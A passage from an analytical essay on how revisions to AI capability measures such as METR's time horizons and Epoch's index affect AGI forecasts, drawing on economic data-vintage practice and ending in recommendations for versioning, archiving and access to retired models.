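The rule has already mattered, because Epoch changed its statistical method in November. A week later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, near the top of the range from 170 up to 175. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by 2.7 points between April and September. If Fable 5.2's score rose by the same amount before the end of the year, the answer would move into the next range even if nobody released a better model. People who bet on this question are therefore predicting Epoch's revisions as well as AI progress.

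Question writers have other options, but each has a drawback. A question tied to version 1.1 of METR's tasks would have kept its meaning but become impossible to settle above 16 hours. Accepting whatever METR reports at the end of the year gives an answer, though possibly about a different quantity. Letting a judge decide can handle unforeseen changes, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision. For questions covering only a year, it may be better to ask about raw results, such as how many of the 19 long software tasks a model will solve. Such a question can still saturate, but settling it doesn't require extrapolating a curve.

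### How much this matters for AGI

The strongest objection to the argument is that the step from any of these measures to AGI is far more uncertain than the measures themselves. According to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), the main dispute is whether an AI that automates AI research would soon match top experts in nearly everything else. People with long timelines often think that progress would depend on data from other fields, which might be slow to collect. METR's study of Anthropic provides no evidence on that question. Models with high scores can also do disappointing work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

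This objection largely defeats the claim that forecasters overstate their certainty about distant dates. Lifland's December forecast gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. A one-year shift from a change of method is tiny compared with that range. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if methodology drift contributes a standard deviation of 1 year and everything else 5, the total is only 5.1 years.

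Methodology drift still affects how people interpret a new median forecast. In April, the median moved by a year and a half, and a change of tasks may have accounted for much of that. Such moves make the news, but the range around a forecast does not show why its median moved.

Another reply is that several measures show similar trends. The ECI, for example, also began to rise roughly twice as fast in 2024. METR reports similar exponential trends in subjects other than software, though the time horizons themselves differ. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* argues that current measurements can be very noisy, but that this doesn't cast doubt on a six-year trend also found in other datasets. This agreement is a good defense of the claim that AI is improving exponentially.

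This defense is weaker for particular dates because the series are not fully independent. METR's time horizons are one of the ECI's benchmarks, and the AI Futures Project's revenue forecast uses the ECI to link revenue to capabilities. In August, the project's three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

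Combining many measures also introduces choices about how to combine them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared actual progress with the pace in their scenario. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction gave 84%. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, after new data, the removal of some old predictions and a lower estimate of how much AI was helping programmers at the start. The project converts the pace into a date for the Automated Coder as follows:

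date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

At 65% of the predicted pace, the date is December 2027, and at 90% it is March 2027.

Defenders of METR's trend can also point out that doubling times are more stable than levels. ErnestScribbler's check changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would move the date of reaching Kokotajlo's one-year threshold by about four months. Errors in the level matter even less for a threshold that far off. METR suggests in a modeling note that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though it finds it hard to rule out anything from no increase to 50%. A 20% increase would bring the date forward by about a month. But neither check covers the choice of tasks, which shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, or the choice of years to fit. A one-year horizon is 15 months further away at a doubling time of 131 days than at 89 days.

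Revisions have moved both the statistics and the forecasts in both directions. METR's new tasks made growth look faster, and its March correction made it look slightly slower. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the project's own model, and then to 2035 before moving earlier again in 2026. Revisions can differ in size, so they may not cancel out, and forecasters have only the current version of the data. But if they can't predict the direction of the next revision, the prospect of one is a reason to widen the range around the median without moving the median itself.

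## Version records, archives and continued access to old models

Anyone who checks an old forecast against today's data may be using figures that the forecaster never saw. Economists had this problem with gross domestic product (GDP), which governments can revise for decades. They solved it by keeping vintages, which are copies of the whole series as it stood on each past date.

### Vintages in economics

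*A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) traces the official figure for US economic growth in the first quarter of 1977. The figure was initially 5.2%, rose to 7.5% three months later and stood at 9.6% after a revision in late 1980. It dropped to 5.6% in early 1986 and was 5.0% by 2000. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would find a revision of 0.2 percentage points and miss the much larger changes in between.

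Five-year averages are steadier but still change. Estimated average growth for 1955 to 1959 rose from 2.7% in the 1995 vintage to 3.2% in the 1999 vintage, about forty years after the period. Between those vintages, the government replaced a weighting method that distorted growth estimates for the distant past.

The economists Croushore and Stark worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which had spent seven years building the data set. Interns and assistants typed in figures from old printed reports, and the team left out any figure whose publication date was in doubt. Croushore and Stark remark that the job would have been easy if someone had saved the data along the way. Statistical agencies generally had not done so; according to a St. Louis Fed presentation, they issued a press release, updated the data and wrote over the old values.

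The Philadelphia data set is still growing, and since 2006 the St. Louis Fed has run a similar archive called ALFRED. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* gives an example from September 2017, when two hurricanes disrupted employment in the southern United States. The first release for that month showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, but later releases showed a gain of as many as 38,000.

Vintages can also change the verdict on past decisions. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, tested a well-known formula for the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the Taylor rule:

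recommended rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its estimated potential. With revised data, the formula closely matches the rates the Federal Reserve set between 1987 and 1992. When Orphanides recalculated the formula's rates from the estimates the Federal Reserve's staff had at the time, the match was noticeably worse.

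In a 1997 draft of the study, Orphanides found that the two sets of recommendations differed by up to nearly 2 percentage points. The output gap averaged −1.25% in the estimates made at the time but −0.23% in data from 1994, a difference that changes the recommended rate by about half a percentage point. In the revised data, the Federal Reserve also kept its rate below the formula's recommendation in 1992, which some observers explained as a response to financial strains. In the data available at the time, the rate was above the recommendation, so the apparent leniency came from the revisions.

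It is easy to make the same mistake with AI forecasts by judging them against revised data. When Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's time horizons in January 2026, the longest was 289 minutes and horizons had been growing by a factor of 4.6 a year since 2023, a trend that would reach 22 hours after a year. METR's next version of the data puts the same model at 320 minutes and annual growth at a factor of 6.9, which would reach 37 hours. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours was close to the trend in the data available at the time, though it looks too cautious against the revised data.

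### Revision policies

Official statisticians also explain in advance how they will handle revisions. In the general policy it adopted in 2023, Eurostat distinguishes three kinds. Routine revisions add information that arrives late, usually on an agreed schedule. Major revisions follow from new definitions or from rarely collected data, such as a census. Eurostat announces these well ahead and, if possible, tells users how large the effect is likely to be. Unscheduled revisions mostly correct errors, so Eurostat can't announce them in advance. Instead, it has criteria for judging how serious an error is and guidelines for informing users.

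Eurostat publishes both its revision policy and its actual practice for each subject. The European code of practice also requires statistical offices to analyze their revisions regularly, as Ireland's statistical office, the CSO, explains. Offices often combine several major changes and make them together every five to ten years, carrying the new values back for a number of years, according to the CMFB's *Guidelines on communication of major statistical revisions* (2007). (The CMFB is a European committee of central bankers and statisticians.)

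Eurostat's three kinds of revision fit AI series fairly well. Late additions to the AI Incident Database are routine revisions, METR's new tasks were a major revision, and its corrected curve fits were unscheduled ones. The five-year timetable is harder to copy, because a test of AI models may not stay useful that long. A test's makers can instead state in advance what will trigger a change. *DeepFact* (2026) has such a rule for its benchmark, which tests how well AI systems check facts in research reports. AI agents help to revise the answer key, and once they have changed about 5% of the answers, people have to review the key again.

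### Records that AI series keep

An analyst can use a dated change log to decide where to allow a break in a trend line. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its model database gives dates, but it lists a new column order alongside a new formula for power use and doesn't give the effect of either. Even one sentence on the size of the effect would help, such as the estimate Barry gave for METR's March 2026 correction.

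A log kept by hand also depends on someone remembering to write each entry, and METR's log omits the January 2026 move to new tasks. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes software that automatically writes a list of changes with every release of MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numbers for uses such as search.

Version numbers let readers see whether two scores come from the same test. EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used open-source testing program, assigns one to each task. But the numbers help only if maintainers raise them for changes that affect scores. MTEB follows a software convention in which the first part of the number changes when old code stops working, the second when maintainers add tasks without affecting existing results, and the third when they fix a bug. A bug fix can still change scores a great deal. Hugging Face's repair of its mathematics grading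 could have counted as the smallest kind of change under MTEB's rule.

*EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark on protecting power grids, has a better rule. It requires a new version for any change that affects comparability, such as a change to the labels, the metrics or the data split. Results that the change doesn't affect keep their old version number. If METR had followed this rule in January, its 102 unchanged tasks would have kept their number, and readers could have compared models on those tasks alone. METR would also have needed a separate number for its testing software, which changed at the same time.

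A frozen snapshot lets others repeat an analysis exactly. Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere using a copy of its database from 7 January 2025, which had 2,361 models. The database has since grown to more than 3,700. Anyone who got a different answer with the current data would struggle to tell whether the cause was new models, revised estimates or a mistake. Epoch also published its code for the comparison, but it used 11 compute estimates, for models such as GPT-4o, that it considered too speculative for the database, so a complete snapshot has to include such additions.

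*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends a digital object identifier (DOI) for each version of a benchmark. Journals use DOIs as permanent references to articles. A DOI for one version should always lead to that version, unlike the address of an ordinary web page, whose owner can replace its contents without warning.

Stored answers let evaluators change the scoring without rerunning the model. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains that Epoch keeps every prompt, answer and score from its own tests and links each run to the exact version of the code. At first, the public code could differ slightly from the code Epoch had used. METR publishes data for both versions of its time horizons, so outsiders can refit the curves, as Nguyen and Fithian did for version 1.1.

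*DeepFact* recommends comparing models over time either on a frozen version of a test or by rescoring their stored answers under a named new version. Rescoring works well when the test's makers correct an answer key, but not when they add questions, because the models have never answered them.

Organizations publish results in many formats, which makes the results harder to combine. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 formats and introduces a shared archive that covered 22,235 models by May 2026. Contributors describe the model, the service or program that ran it, and the settings. They mark an unknown setting as missing instead of assuming a default. The archive accepts incomplete records, so its size is a poor guide to how many scores are comparable.

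Few producers of AI statistics run their old and new methods in parallel. Those that don't should at least keep the old series available, as the Census Bureau does with a table of results from its old question on AI use.

Advance notice of a closure gives others time to copy the data and measure an overlap with a successor. Ai2 gave notice for its leaderboards, while users of Papers with Code were still looking for missing datasets after its move to Hugging Face. *BetterBench* (2024), a study of benchmark quality, describes a retirement stage in which benchmark makers inform users and archive the data, code and documentation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for describing AI evaluations, has entries for a retirement plan and the conditions that should trigger a review.

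### When old models disappear

The GDP figures for 1977 kept changing partly because tax returns and other records kept arriving. New information about an AI model comes mostly from running it on new tests, which stops when the developer withdraws the model. This is one reason METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1.

Developers retire models quickly. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) compared the publication dates of 5,242 papers with the retirement dates of the models they used. In 42% of cases, the developer had already retired the model or was due to do so within two years of publication. Among models with a known retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

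*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, developers had deprecated at least one model used in 71.6% of those 20,575 papers, and had shut down at least one used in 34.3%. The lower figure is the better measure of lost access, because a deprecated model keeps working until its shutdown date. That figure has probably risen since June, because OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4, the most used closed model in the sample, for retirement in October. Only 14% of model mentions gave an exact version, so readers often can't tell which model produced a result.

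The withdrawals now affect the two models that anchor the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 28 October 2025 as the retirement date of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Epoch can keep the models' existing results and fixed scores, but it will no longer be able to run either model on new benchmarks through the developers' standard services. It will have to link those benchmarks to the scale through other models.

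METR has a similar problem. At least five of the seven models with both an old and a new time horizon will be unavailable on the standard services by the same date: the March 2023 version of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5.

Developers usually give enough notice before retiring a model for a last round of tests. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, though it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A last round can use only the tests that exist by then, so it can't provide results for a task suite that METR designs a year later.

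*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight model variants in the study were withdrawn about a month after the measurements, and concludes that nobody can re-examine them. But anyone with suitable hardware can still run at least one of the four, Gemma 3 12B, because Google has published its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Reproducing the exact setup of the withdrawn service may be harder.

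A model that is still available may not run under the conditions of the original test. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the new version of its programming interface. Evaluators repeating an old test at a particular temperature have to use an older version of the interface, and that does not work with newer models.

### Preserved weights and access for evaluators

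In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that retiring models restricts research on them, but it doesn't promise evaluators access to retired models. It says it has to retire models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitment as going beyond anything at other AI labs, but thought finding practical ways to preserve access remained a large task.

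Claude Opus 3 is a partial exception. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its website and, on request, through its programming interface. The company intends to grant these requests liberally, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but it has made no such commitment for other models. OpenAI can sometimes provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but developers must arrange this with its sales team, and a nonprofit evaluator may not be able to afford it.

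Occasional access would be enough to measure trends. A developer could bring back a few stored models for a month whenever METR or Epoch changed its tests. That would cost far less than serving every old model to the public all year, but neither developer's policy includes it.

Open-weight models are a safer way to link old and new tests, because a developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. But the most capable models are usually closed, so open ones may not cover the top of the scale, where forecasters most need models scored on both tests.

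### Leaks, costs and outdated versions

Publishing test questions and answers can contaminate future models. Epoch puts a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, in front of its logs. This should reduce accidental copying, but it can't stop a person from downloading the logs and reposting them.

A sealed deposit offers more protection. The makers give the full test and its answers to a trusted archive, which releases them on a fixed date or when the test is retired. They can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files, so that anyone can later check that the files haven't been altered. Orphanides's study depended on a similar delayed release, since the Federal Reserve publishes its staff forecasts after five years. Five years is a long time in AI, but a saturated test could be released sooner because there is little left to protect. San Joaquin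 and colleagues would also allow authorized use of retired benchmarks, for example by researchers who study benchmarks.

Parallel runs take money and staff time, so it makes sense to reserve them for changes that matter. If only the scoring changes, rescoring stored answers is much cheaper. If the tasks change, running a well-chosen set of models can be enough. Waiting too long can make the comparison impossible. The Philadelphia Fed could rebuild its data vintages from printed reports, but if nobody ran a test on a model before its developer withdrew the model, there is no record from which to recover the result.

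An archive also preserves mistakes. A writer who finds an old FrontierMath score may cite it without knowing that many of the problems in version 1 were faulty. Deleting the old version would prevent such citations, but then nobody could check what had changed. Batzner and colleagues built an archive in which nobody can alter an accepted record. Contributors handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions.

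San Joaquin and colleagues want a deprecated benchmark to carry a notice similar to a journal retraction, backed by a report on how to interpret past results. If the benchmark's makers have abandoned it, a government agency or an industry group could issue the notice, and there would be an appeals process. Such a notice won't reach every spreadsheet and news article that contains an old score. Showing the version number next to the benchmark's name, which they also recommend, may therefore do more good, because people are likely to copy the two together.

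### A minimum record

A useful record can be short. For each value, readers need its date and a description of exactly what was measured. For AI models, Dong and colleagues propose recording the exact version, the service that provided access, the retirement status, and a plan for checking the results after the model is gone. They also ask for the cost. For the series as a whole, five things are enough:

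1. A dated entry for every change of method, with its estimated effect
2. A version label on every value
3. A dated copy of the series from before each change
4. The underlying results and code, either public or in a sealed deposit
5. Results under both methods for some of the same cases

Here is how one major series from each family compares:

| Record | Epoch's model database | METR's time horizons | BTOS | AI Incident Database |
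|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes and effects | Dates only | Effects published, log incomplete | Date only | Dates only |
| Version labels | Unclear | Yes | Separate old series | Unclear |
| Old values | Unclear | Yes for January 2026, unclear for March | Yes | Yes |
| Underlying results | Notes on each estimate | Run data public, most tasks private | Individual answers restricted | Sources and their dates |
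| Overlap | No | Yes for January 2026, unclear for November | None published | No |

METR has the most nearly complete record. Epoch could close its main gap at almost no cost by publishing a dated copy of its database every month with a DOI. The AI Incident Database's editors could apply both their old and new rules to the same hundred submissions. If METR hasn't yet run GPT-5 and o3 on its second task suite, it can do so through OpenAI's standard service only until 11 December.
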